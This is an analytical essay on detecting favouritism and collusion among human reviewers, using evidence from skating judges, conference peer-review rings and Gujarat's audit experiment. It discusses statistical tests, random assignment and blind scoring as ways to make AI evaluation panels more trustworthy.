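Zitzewitz reads the higher marks from other skating judges as evidence of vote trading, in which judges agree to favour one another's skaters. Judges who dislike standing out might move their marks towards the high mark from the skater's compatriot, but that would not explain why skaters also benefited when a compatriot judged a different event. Vote trading could explain it, because known deals had often spanned several events.

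Braeunig doubts that vote trading adds much, noting that Zitzewitz's later estimate of the total benefit of having a compatriot judge was no larger than other studies' estimates of simple favouritism. That comparison seems weak. The total benefit presumably describes a skater's marks from the whole panel, and on a panel of nine, one judge's favouritism moves the average by only a ninth of its size. If the panel's average rises by as much as one biased judge's mark normally would, other judges have probably helped.

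Scores alone rarely prove that reviewers colluded. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge admitted colluding over the pairs event and later retracted the admission, but analyses of the scores found no direct evidence of misconduct by her. Detecting coordination requires tests that look for patterns across reviewers' scores rather than an average gap.

### When skating hid its judges' names

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It argued that secrecy would disrupt vote trading, because judges could break a deal without their partners finding out. This sensible argument is also one reason elections use secret ballots. But secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the judges. The union altered score sheets from past competitions to hide who had given each mark.

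When marks are anonymous, an analyst can no longer compare a judge's mark for a compatriot with the other judges' marks, and can only compare skaters' results with and without a compatriot on the panel. If one of nine judges adds 0.2 points, the average rises by about 0.02, and the analyst has to detect that change among all the other differences between competitions.

Zitzewitz nevertheless estimated that bias grew by about 20% after the change, and concluded that transparency was the better approach, but the rise was not statistically significant. Braeunig also gives figures from Zitzewitz's research that seem to show bias falling. The benefit of a compatriot judge was 17.8% of the normal spread of judges' marks under the old scoring system and 13.7% under the new one. The union had also enlarged the panels, made scoring more objective and begun to drop three of 12 judges' scores at random,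 so nobody can isolate the effect of anonymity. The safest conclusion is that hiding the names did not clearly reduce bias and made it much harder to measure.

The union went back to attaching judges' names to their marks before the 2016–17 season, according to *home country preference analysis* (2018). BuzzFeed News then found a home-country advantage of 3.4 points across 17 high-level competitions, and of 3.9 points at the 2018 Olympics. Naming the judges evidently didn't stop the favouritism, but it let the union act against individuals. After those Games the union suspended two Chinese judges on suspicion of favouring Chinese skaters, according to Dumoulin and Mercier's *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*.

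Publicity can also harm judges who have done nothing wrong. BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics* reports that fans attacked a French judge's scores after a French pair beat an American one in ice dance at the 2026 Olympics. The International Skating Union replied that a range of scores was normal. A single competition produces far too few scores to settle such a dispute.

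Publishing AI reviewers' names next to their scores has another drawback. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer would know that the developer could look up every harsh mark, just as a national skating federation can check whether its judge was loyal. An evaluation organisation could avoid this by replacing each name with a permanent code and telling an independent analyst which reviewers have ties to which developers. The analyst could then publish the estimated affiliation effect without naming anyone. On small panels even the codes would have to stay private, since a developer might recognise a former employee from a few details. The public would have to trust the analyst, but would learn far more than skating fans could between 2002 and 2016.

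### Other explanations for a gap

Reviewers who helped to build a system may notice strengths that others miss, so a real gap between the scores of reviewers with and without ties doesn't prove favouritism. One way to check is to test whose scores better predict something the organisation can measure later, such as how many faults users report. If the tied reviewers' higher scores are more accurate, the organisation should be wary of correcting them. Reviewers with ties can be both better informed and biased, as research on grant panels has found.

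Reviewers may also score a developer's systems highly because they share its idea of good work. Someone who spent five years at a company that prizes cautious answers may sincerely prefer them. BuzzFeed News' *The Edge* mentions a similar possibility in skating, where judges' high scores for compatriots could reflect a taste for a regional style. Braeunig cites Cold War research in which East and West German judges scored alike despite their opposing governments, though the statistics in the original study were flawed. To separate taste from loyalty, an analyst could look at reviewers who learned the same approach elsewhere and have no stake in the developer. If they score its systems as generously as its former employees do, taste is the likelier cause.

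Investigators can also check whether favouritism grows with the stakes, since a sincere preference should be about as strong in a minor test as in a major one. In men's freeski halfpipe under the old rule, judges favoured compatriots by 0.64 points in finals and 0.21 in qualifying rounds. The difference suggests deliberate help, though it is just within the range that chance could produce. In the women's events the difference was much smaller, with 0.48 points in finals and 0.39 in qualifying rounds.

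The organisation should remove reviewers who knowingly inflate scores out of loyalty. If a reviewer's scores honestly reflect their taste, it may be enough to include other reviewers with different tastes.

Some reviewers may be so anxious to look fair that they mark their old employer down. If half the tied reviewers add 0.8 points and the other half subtract 0.8, the average affiliation effect is zero and the test detects nothing, even though every one of them is biased. An analyst can look for this by estimating a separate effect for each tied reviewer and checking whether the effects vary more than noise would explain, but this requires many more scores per reviewer. The organisation should decide on this check before it sees the results, because testing reviewers one by one produces false alarms, just as testing many funders does.

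## Detecting reviewers who coordinate their scores

Reviewers who agree to shape scores may have no recorded tie to any developer, so a comparison of tied and untied reviewers can miss them. Analysts can instead look for reviewers whose residuals match too closely, who return favours when they judge one another, or who ask to review one another's work unusually often. Most research on these signs comes from computer science conferences, where the people who submit papers also review them. Researchers have no large set of confirmed colluders, so they mostly test their methods on simulated rings.

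### Residuals that agree too closely

Honest reviewers often give similar scores because they are judging the same work. Suppose two of them score four answers whose true quality the analyst knows, and neither is harsh or lenient overall:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| First reviewer's score | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Second reviewer's score | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

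The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. The first reviewer's residuals are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the second's are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The residuals have the same sign on two answers and opposite signs on the other two, so their correlation is zero, and the agreement in the raw scores came entirely from the quality of the answers.

For reviewers a and b, the residual correlation is:

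r<sub>ab</sub> = Σ e<sub>ia</sub>e<sub>ib</sub> ÷ √(Σ e<sub>ia</sub>² × Σ e<sub>ib</sub>²)

Here e<sub>ia</sub> is reviewer a's residual on output i, and the sums cover every output that both reviewers scored. If the second reviewer had copied the first one's scores, the residual correlation would be 1.

In practice the analyst has to estimate quality from the scores, and this alone makes honest reviewers' residuals correlate. If five reviewers score every output and the analyst measures residuals from the panel's average, honest pairs will show a correlation of about −0.25. This is because the residuals on each output add up to zero, so when one is high the others must be lower. If the analyst instead estimates quality from the three reviewers outside the pair, the correlation is about +0.25, because any error in that estimate shifts both residuals the same way. On a panel of 20 the figures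 shrink to about −0.05 and +0.05. It is therefore safer to compare a suspicious pair's correlation with those of other pairs on the same panel than with zero.

Two reviewers who stand out as a pair still may not have coordinated. They may have had the same teacher or misread the same instruction. They may both have ties to one developer and favour it independently, so the analyst should subtract the affiliation effect first. They may also have drafted their reviews with the same AI model and repeated its mistakes. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) cites estimates that 15 to 21% of reviews at recent leading conferences show signs of help from a language model.

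### False alarms among many pairs

A pool of 40 reviewers contains 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs. If an analyst flags every pair whose residual correlation is so high that chance would produce it only 1% of the time, the test will flag about eight pairs even when nobody is colluding. Those pairs could include as many as 16 reviewers.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 780 pairs to 5%, the analyst flags only pairs with a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 780, or about 0.00006. If each pair has scored 100 outputs in common, the residual correlation needed for a flag rises from about 0.23 to about 0.37.

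The correction protects innocent reviewers but misses more guilty ones. At the 1% threshold, the analyst would catch a pair with a true residual correlation of 0.3 about 76% of the time, but after the correction only about 22% of the time. For the analyst to catch them 80% of the time after the correction, the pair would need to have scored about 230 outputs in common.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs, instead of the chance of having any at all. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that meets the following condition, and flags every pair up to that point:

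p-value ≤ rank × acceptable share of false alarms ÷ number of tests

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.00004, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.004, and the analyst will accept 10% of flags being false alarms. The fourth p-value is below its limit of 4 × 0.10 ÷ 780, or about 0.0005, but the fifth is above its limit of about 0.0006. If no later p-value meets its limit, the procedure flags four pairs, while Bonferroni would flag two. The looser rule suits a first screening that leads only to a closer look. If someone could lose a contract because of a flag, the organisation should use Bonferroni.

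The 780 pairs also overlap, since each reviewer belongs to 39 of them. An analyst can allow for this by shuffling each reviewer's residuals among the outputs thousands of times and recording the highest correlation across all pairs each time. The analyst then flags an actual pair only if its correlation is higher than 95% of those maximums. Whichever method the analyst chooses, the count must include every test, so checking 780 pairs for three different signs counts as 2,340 tests.

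### Returned favours

Two authors at a conference may end up reviewing each other's papers, which organisers call a two-cycle. *Combating Collusion Rings Is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2022) describes a longer cycle, in which each reviewer judges a paper by the next reviewer and the last judges a paper by the first.

An analyst can measure a favour as the average residual in the scores one reviewer gives another's work, and a returned favour as the smaller of the pair's two averages. If one reviewer scores the other's work 1.2 points too high on average and the other scores theirs 0.9 points too high, the returned favour is 0.9. If the second reviewer instead scores the first's work 0.1 points too low, the returned favour is −0.1, which looks more like one-sided admiration than an exchange of favours.

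Two-cycles, in which two reviewers are assigned each other's papers, are fairly common even where nobody has shown collusion. Large conferences often let reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, and software uses the bids to assign papers. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference had to match 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers in its first phase. The previous year's method would have created 950 two-cycles in which each reviewer had bid on the other's paper. A new method that penalised such pairs created none and kept 97.2% of the achievable match between papers and reviewers' expertise.

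Some of those 950 pairs would have appeared to collude by chance. If honest residuals follow a normal distribution, about one review in six is at least a standard deviation too generous. Both reviews in a two-cycle would be that generous about 2.5% of the time, or in 24 innocent pairs. Most pairs at a conference review each other only once, so an analyst has no other scores that could clear them.

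The next year's conference produced direct evidence that people were trying to trade reviews. In a letter to its community, AAAI (2026) said it had received reports and evidence of private discussions that may have aimed to coordinate bids. The organisers banned two-cycles based on mutual bids from the main assignment rounds and discouraged other two-cycles, which they acknowledged can occur naturally. They also promised to audit the reviews in any remaining two-cycles for unsupported scores. Penalties range from rejection of a paper without review to bans of several years. The letter named no one and reported no confirmed case.

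### Dense groups in the bidding

If ten authors bid on one another's papers and the organisers assign reviews partly by bids, the group will stand out as a dense cluster in a graph of who bid on whose work. The density of a group is:

density = links present ÷ links possible

A link runs from one reviewer to another if the first bid on at least one of the second's papers. Ten reviewers have 90 possible links, because each can bid on the papers of nine others.

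*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether existing algorithms could find collusion rings from bids and authorship alone. The first dataset contained real bids by 596 reviewers on 526 papers at AAMAS 2021, a conference on AI agents. It did not include the papers' authors, so for each paper the researchers randomly chose three people who had declared a conflict with it and treated them as its authors. The second dataset, S2ORC, covered 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers, with real authorship but artificial bids.

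The researchers treated all of these bids as honest and then added rings of their own. They picked authors at random and added bids between them until the group reached a chosen density. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of size and density, and compared the people each algorithm named with the true ring:

overlap = people on both lists ÷ people on either list

One classic algorithm, which looks for the group with the most links per member, performed very badly because it kept returning groups that were far too large. A ring of ten reviewers who all bid on one another has 90 links, or nine per member. A hundred honest reviewers who each bid on the work of ten others in the group have 1,000 links, or ten per member, so the algorithm returns the honest group instead of the ring.

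A second approach corrects for size by subtracting a third of the possible links. The ring then scores 90 − 30 = 60, and the hundred honest reviewers score 1,000 − 3,300 = −2,300. But 30 honest specialists with 45% of their possible links would score about 101, more than the ring. They could have that many links because people in a small field bid on one another's work out of interest.

Jecmen and colleagues also tried TellTail, which measures how many more links a group has than expected if links were random, and Fraudar, which other researchers built to find fake product reviews and fake followers. TellTail had already detected fraudulent followers on Twitter, and it was by far the best of the algorithms they ran on the AAMAS graph of links between reviewers. They then adapted one of the algorithms to a graph that showed reviewers and papers separately.

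None of these algorithms reliably identified the colluders. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best average overlap with the true ring was 31%, slightly less than the 33% an algorithm would score by naming ten people and getting five right. The algorithms missed even some rings that were denser than any honest group of the same size. Undetected colluders could get assigned to up to 30% of the ring's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

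Jecmen and colleagues conclude that popular existing tools cannot effectively detect collusion from bids and authorship, but they do not claim to have proved that detection is impossible. Their datasets may differ from a real conference, because AAMAS reviewers could opt out of sharing their bids and the researchers had to reconstruct who wrote each paper. They suggest adding data on the strength of each bid, past co-authorship and how closely a paper matches a reviewer's own work.

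A later simulation, *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), tried using the strength of bids. An AI model used the profiles of 140 researchers to bid on and review 100 invented papers, first with everyone honest and then with some reviewers in rings of two or three. With 18 colluders, one search for dense groups caught 16 of them but flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers in all, mainly because reviewers with the same expertise bid on the same papers. When only the strongest bids were counted, TellTail flagged about four people, of whom about three were colluders, and missed the other 15 or so.

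The simulated colluders were easier to detect from their scores than from their bids. On a ten-point scale, they scored their partners' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers of the same papers did. The average score across the whole conference rose by only 0.13 points, so organisers who watched the overall average would probably have missed the collusion. The two-point gap reflects how one AI model interpreted an instruction to help its partners, and human colluders might behave differently.

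### Removing a group and recounting

An evaluation organisation can also ask what would have happened without a suspected group. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which winners pay for the loss they cause to the other bidders. The auctioneer finds that loss by working out the result as if a winner had never taken part. If two people bid $10 and $8 for a painting, the first bidder wins and pays $8, the painting's value to the second bidder, who would otherwise have got it.

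For peer review, the researchers remove all the reviews that a suspected group wrote and recalculate which papers the conference would accept. They measure three things:

- how many of the group's own papers lose their places
- how much other people's papers gain in average score
- how widely reviewers disagreed about the group's papers in the first place

Suppose a conference accepts 100 papers, including six by members of a ten-person group. Without the group's reviews, it would accept only three of the six. The group's influence on its own papers is therefore three of the 100 acceptances, or three percentage points. The analyst then repeats the calculation for 200 random groups of ten. If none has as much influence, the p-value is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.005.

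Rabinovitz and colleagues tried three tests for coordinated scoring on scores from ICLR 2021, a large machine learning conference, after altering some of them to imitate collusion. When the researchers specified which group to examine, the three tests together caught most kinds of collusion ring almost every time once the ring had about 20 members. A ring that size would be a small fraction of a conference's reviewers but could be an entire panel in AI evaluation.

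Organisers usually don't know whom to suspect, so the researchers also built a search. It sorts 6,385 reviewers into 79 clusters by research interests and institutions, then adds and removes people to make each promising cluster look more suspicious. Each of the three measures produces its own list of suspects. The combined list included about 80% of a ring's members, but at most about 55% of the people on it were guilty. For small rings, the combined list had about 150 names, so at least 120 of them would be innocent if the ring had 30 members. Keeping only people who appeared on at least two lists raised the share who were guilty above 90% for larger rings but identified only about a fifth of the members.

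To correct for multiple tests, the researchers compare each final group with the highest score among 79 random groups in every shuffle. This may not be strict enough, because the search adjusts its own groups many times to raise their scores but does not adjust the random ones. When the researchers ran the whole search on data without a ring, it raised no significant alarm, and they concluded that it had "structural immunity to false alarms" in an honest conference.

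That conclusion is too strong. The ICLR data did not identify the reviewers, so the researchers matched the scores to reviewers at random. This removed any tendency of honest reviewers in the same field to like the same papers, which is the most likely cause of false alarms at a real conference.

### Why some deals hold

Xing and Brian ask, in a theoretical study, why strangers would honour a deal to trade reviews. They found public posts in which reviewers looked for partners to bid on each other's papers and return high scores. Earlier research had mostly assumed that colluders were colleagues who already trusted one another. The posts are evidence that people tried to recruit partners, but they do not show how many trades took place.

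In their model, strangers who meet only once have no reason to agree to trade inflated reviews. Once a reviewer has the partner's paper, inflating the review takes effort and risks punishment but doesn't help the reviewer's own paper, because the partner decides separately what to write. Each therefore does better by reviewing honestly, and both can foresee this.

The deal can hold if the two expect to trade again. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, so they can tell whether a partner kept a promise. Conferences come round every few months, and members of a recruitment group can remember who cheated. Xing and Brian show that a deal is stable only if the partners put enough weight on the future, on a scale from 0 to 1:

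weight needed = (expected penalty + effort) ÷ benefit + cost of a bid ÷ (chance of assignment × benefit)

Suppose an inflated review is worth 10 units to the person who receives it and takes 1 unit of effort to write. A bid takes 0.5 units and leads to an assignment half the time. If the organisers catch 5% of inflated reviews and the penalty is 50 units, the expected penalty is 2.5 units. The weight needed is 3.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.45. Ignoring impatience, the deal can last if the partners are at least 45% likely to trade again. If the organisers catch 10%, the weight needed rises to 0.70. Above 16%, it exceeds 1 and no deal can last.

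Xing and Brian conclude that better detection achieves little until it is good enough to make deals collapse. Nobody knows how good that is, because conferences don't publish the figures needed to calculate it. We can be more confident about the direction of the effects than about any particular threshold. Harsher penalties, closer monitoring of public recruitment and a lower chance of being assigned a chosen paper should all make deals harder to sustain.

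In their simulation of a conference with 6,000 papers, 70 honest papers lost their places when 5% of reviewers colluded in the most damaging way the researchers tried. The average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, because the papers that took those places were almost as good. Organisers who checked only the average quality would miss the harm to the honest authors.

The model gives AI evaluators a reason to keep individual scores confidential, because a colluding reviewer who can't see a partner's score can't check whether the partner kept the deal. The skating union's experience suggests an independent analyst should still see the full scores.

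In November 2025, a bug in the conference platform OpenReview exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) says ICLR was much more affected than its own review system, where reviewers had already finalised nearly all their reviews. Only a small number of very late reviews there could have been improperly influenced. The leak made it possible for people to contact reviewers, but it is not in itself evidence that anyone colluded. Organisers can compare scores from before and after such a leak if their system records every change.

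### Paying for informative scores

Peer prediction is meant to make honest scoring more profitable, rather than to detect coordination afterwards. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for cases where nobody can check whether a report is correct. Their scheme uses one reviewer's report to predict another's and pays the first reviewer more when the prediction is accurate.

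Simply paying reviewers to agree would fail, because they could all pass every answer. A later scheme by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh subtracts the agreement that reviewers would reach on unrelated items. In simplified form:

average payment = agreement rate on the same answer − agreement rate on different answers

Suppose half the answers are good and two reviewers each independently judge an answer correctly 80% of the time. Their verdicts will match 68% of the time when they score the same answer (0.8² + 0.2²) and 50% of the time when they score different answers. Each reviewer earns the difference between these rates, which is 0.18 on average. If the reviewers pass every answer, both rates are 100% and they earn nothing.

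The scheme fails when reviewers coordinate. If the two agree to pass long answers and fail short ones, and half the answers are long, their scores will always match on the same answer and match half the time on different ones. Each then earns 0.50, almost three times the honest payment, without reading anything. Honest reporting is still a stable outcome, because neither reviewer gains by abandoning it alone, but reviewers who coordinate can reach another stable outcome that pays more.

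An evaluation organisation can limit the damage by mixing in answers whose correct mark it already knows and paying reviewers for accuracy on those. This works best on clear-cut answers, because it would be hard to say which mark was correct for the HealthBench conversations where physicians disagreed. Peer prediction can also punish a reviewer who notices a serious fault that everyone else has missed, even though safety evaluations especially need such reviewers.

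### Applying the methods to AI evaluation

Reviewers of AI systems mostly judge companies' products, so they usually can't trade high scores for their own work. They could still trade favours on behalf of developers. If one reviewer used to work for developer A and another for developer B, an analyst can check whether each scores the other's former employer too generously. The case for an investigation would be stronger if both scored a third developer's systems normally.

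The people who build benchmarks sometimes judge one another. The experts behind *APEX-Agents* both wrote and reviewed tasks, and GDPval's lead reviewers promoted others from the same pool. An organisation could look for returned favours among such experts much as a conference would among its reviewers. Methods based on bids would be less useful, except where experts choose their own tasks.

Panels in AI evaluation are often small, which helps with some tests and rules out others. A panel of six has only 15 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is a much less strict 0.003. If its members all score the same few hundred outputs, each pair will have scored far more of the same items than two conference reviewers ever do. But if three of the six collude, an analyst can't tell from the scores alone which three are honest. Rabinovitz and colleagues also say their method needs an honest majority.

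Jecmen and colleagues warn that a false accusation can do enormous damage to a reviewer's reputation and career, and say organisers should investigate thoroughly before acting. An organisation that evaluates AI systems can start by giving a flagged pair new outputs to score separately, without naming the developers. If their residuals still match, shared training or taste is more likely to explain it. The organisation has a better reason to ask the reviewers whether they discussed their scores if the match disappears. It should also give reviewers a confidential way to report any offer of a deal, since AAAI learned of the suspected bidding deals because people reported them.

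## Random assignment, blind scoring and central payment

Statistical tests miss many reviewers who favour a developer, and Jecmen and colleagues could not reliably find collusion rings from bids. An evaluation organisation can also limit what such reviewers can do, even if it never identifies them. It can assign reviewers partly at random, hide whose system produced an answer, and have someone other than the developer pay the reviewers. There is almost no data on how well these measures work in AI evaluation, so most of the evidence comes from peer review and pollution audits in India.

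### Random assignment with a cap

Conference software usually gives each paper to the best-matched reviewers, so a reviewer who understands the method can bid strategically to get a particular paper. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed capping the probability that any given reviewer is assigned any given paper. In an AI evaluation, the papers would be the outputs or reports to be scored.

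Let S<sub>ri</sub> be how well reviewer r's expertise matches item i, and let x<sub>ri</sub> be the chance that this reviewer gets the item. A computer finds the chances that give the highest expected total match:

maximise Σ S<sub>ri</sub>x<sub>ri</sub>

It must respect these limits:

- each reviewer's chances add up to no more than the number of items he or she can take
- each item's chances add up to exactly the number of reviewers it needs
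- every x<sub>ri</sub> lies between 0 and q

This is a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. On data from a conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, the whole method took about 41 seconds.

Suppose an item needs one reviewer, and five people have match scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Without a cap, the best-matched person always gets the item. With a cap of q = 0.5, the top two each get it half the time, and the average match is 0.85. With q = 0.2, all five have an equal chance, and the average falls to 0.70.

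The computer then turns the chances into an actual assignment. If two reviewers each have a 50% chance of getting each of two items, four separate coin tosses could leave one item with no reviewer. The method instead tosses one coin to decide which reviewer gets which item. Larger problems need many such steps, but each reviewer's chance of getting each item stays as the linear programme set it.

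With the cap q set at 0.2, a reviewer who has promised to help with a particular item gets it at most one time in five. Two partners both get it at most 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if the draws are independent. The cap also limits a reviewer who wants to mark down a competitor's work. It makes reviewers harder to identify too, because a developer with all the match scores and the software could be no more than 20% sure, from those alone, that a given person had reviewed an item.

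Jecmen and colleagues simulated one dishonest reviewer who bid for a single paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, the reviewer with the eighth-best match never got the paper without bidding but could guarantee it by bidding. The hundredth-best could get a better than one-in-four chance by bidding. Capping the probability of each assignment at 0.5 limited every reviewer to a one-in-two chance. The cap slightly raised the chances of some very poorly matched reviewers, because it spreads each paper over more people. However, organisers would find a bid from someone in the wrong field easier to spot.

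### What the cap costs

With a cap of 0.5, assignments on the conference data reached 90.8% of the best possible total match. A cap of 0.2 permits fewer assignments, so the total match on the same data can be no higher. Xing and Brian report a measured loss of 5 to 15% from the method. These figures describe how well reviewers' expertise fits the papers, and a 9% worse fit does not necessarily make the reviews 9% worse.

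A more serious problem is that small panels can't keep each reviewer's chance of being assigned an item low. If each item needs three reviewers and nobody may have more than a 20% chance of getting it, at least 15 people must be qualified to score it (3 ÷ 0.2). With a panel of six, the cap can't be lower than 50%. If only three people understand a developer's safeguards, all three are certain to review them, and the method offers no protection.

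The organisation can set a different cap for each pairing of reviewer and item. It might use 0.2 in general, 0.05 for a reviewer with an old tie to the developer, and zero for one with a current tie, which amounts to recusal. It can also sort reviewers into groups and forbid two members of a group from scoring the same item. When Jecmen and colleagues did this with groups of 15, in addition to a cap of 0.5, the quality of the match did not fall any further. An AI evaluator could put a developer's former employees in one group, so that no more than one of them scored any output. Splitting up every pair on an arbitrary list of suspicious pairs is much harder, and no known method does it quickly in every case.

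The cap has little effect on a pool's overall leaning. If nine of 30 reviewers favour developer A and everyone has the same chance of getting each item, those nine will still give about 30% of the scores. A reviewer with a 20% chance of getting each of A's 100 outputs will score about 20 of them and can favour A every time. Random assignment makes it hard to arrange a particular score, so it is most useful when a few items matter far more than the rest.

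It also disrupts deals because, as Xing and Brian point out, a colluder whose partner fails to get the paper can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid. If each bid has a 20% chance of success, about a third of partners who bid every time would still have failed after five conferences. In the earlier example of their formula, cutting a bid's chance of success from 50% to 20% raises the weight that partners must put on future trades from 0.45 to 0.60.

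Later researchers have tried to get more randomness for the same loss of expertise. If four reviewers match an item equally well and q is 0.5, the original method may give two of them a 50% chance each and the others none, although giving all four a 25% chance would match expertise just as well and be less predictable. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) changes the goal so that each increase in one reviewer's chance counts for less than the last, which favors spreading the chances across reviewers. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026) continues this work.

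Random assignment also helps with research. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses it to estimate how other ways of assigning papers would have performed. An organisation that evaluates AI systems could use random assignment to improve a test for favouritism, because nobody could have steered a developer's best outputs to reviewers friendly with that developer. The organisation would have to record each reviewer's chance of getting each item, since experts in a field would still be more likely to get some items than others.

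### Blind scoring

Evaluators can use random assignment to limit who scores an item and blind scoring to limit what the reviewer knows about it. GDPval's graders compared unlabelled pieces of work, so a grader who wanted to help OpenAI would first have had to figure out which piece came from one of its models.

In a conference experiment reported in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin assigned four reviewers to each paper, two who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. For top companies, the odds of a favourable recommendation were about 2.1 times as high, which would raise an even chance to about 68%. The experiment measured the effect of prestige, so reviewers with money at stake could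 respond to names more or less strongly.

Removing the label doesn't always hide the source. Chatbots have characteristic wording and layout, and some name themselves in their answers. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well in GDPval on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, so a grader who knew Claude's style might have recognised it. If a model is already on sale, a reviewer could also ask it the same question and compare the answers.

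Suppose a reviewer sees one answer from developer A and one from a rival, guesses which is A's, and gives that answer 0.8 extra points. The average advantage to A is:

advantage = 0.8 × (2 × share of guesses that are right − 1)

If the reviewer is right half the time, A gains nothing, because the rival receives the favour just as often. At 75%, A gains 0.4 points, and at 100% it gains the full 0.8.

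An organisation can measure how well blind scoring hides the developer's identity by asking reviewers to guess the developer after they submit their scores. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2018), by Claire Le Goues and colleagues, used a similar method at three computer science conferences and found that 74 to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess of an author. Reviewers of AI systems would probably guess better, since they have only a handful of leading developers to choose from.

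Evaluators can remove a model's name and put every answer in the same font and template. But if a client would care about a report's layout, a common template removes part of what the reviewers are supposed to judge. Having another AI model rewrite the answers would hide more of the style, but it could also correct mistakes or add new ones.

Organisers could also use blinding to separate loyalty from taste. They could show the labels to half of the reviewers with ties to A and half of those without ties. If the tied reviewers favoured A's system by 0.8 points with labels and 0.2 without, about 0.6 points would come from knowing which system was A's. The other 0.2 could reflect a sincere preference for A's style or correct guesses about the source.

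Blinding offers little protection when the evaluator is embedded in the company. METR's staff at Anthropic know whose safeguards they are examining, and they could not do the work otherwise. An organisation could remove the company's name from their findings and have a second panel rate how serious they are. But the technical details would often identify the company, and the embedded team would still decide what the panel saw.

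### The Gujarat experiment

An evaluation organisation can't assign reviewers at random if developers choose their own evaluators. The best evidence on taking that choice away from companies comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

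Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions each year. The auditors, the factories and the regulator all agreed that the results were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had not taken.

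The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, in unannounced visits that usually took place within a couple of weeks
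- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others 35,000 or 40,000

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat measurements at some of these plants, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare how honest auditors were under the two systems.

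Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced this by 80%, to roughly 5%.

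Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant in the new system than at a plant that had hired it directly. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered, because the improvement can't be explained simply by honest firms joining the new system.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence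 of the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in honesty.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts support one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could secretly pay its randomly assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still win business. And if the fee were too low to cover the measurements, even an independent auditor would be tempted to invent them.

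*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to their funder, describes a companion experiment with less encouraging results. The regulator more than doubled its own inspections at a random half of a larger group of plants and cited those plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggest that the extra inspections had little effect because the plants were still several steps away from costly penalties.

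According to the same report, the new audit system cost an extra $400 or so per plant per year for proper audits and $180 for repeat checks. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that prevents both auditors and officials from influencing who audits whom. 3ie (2019), the funder, confirms that the regulator also adopted a fixed fee.

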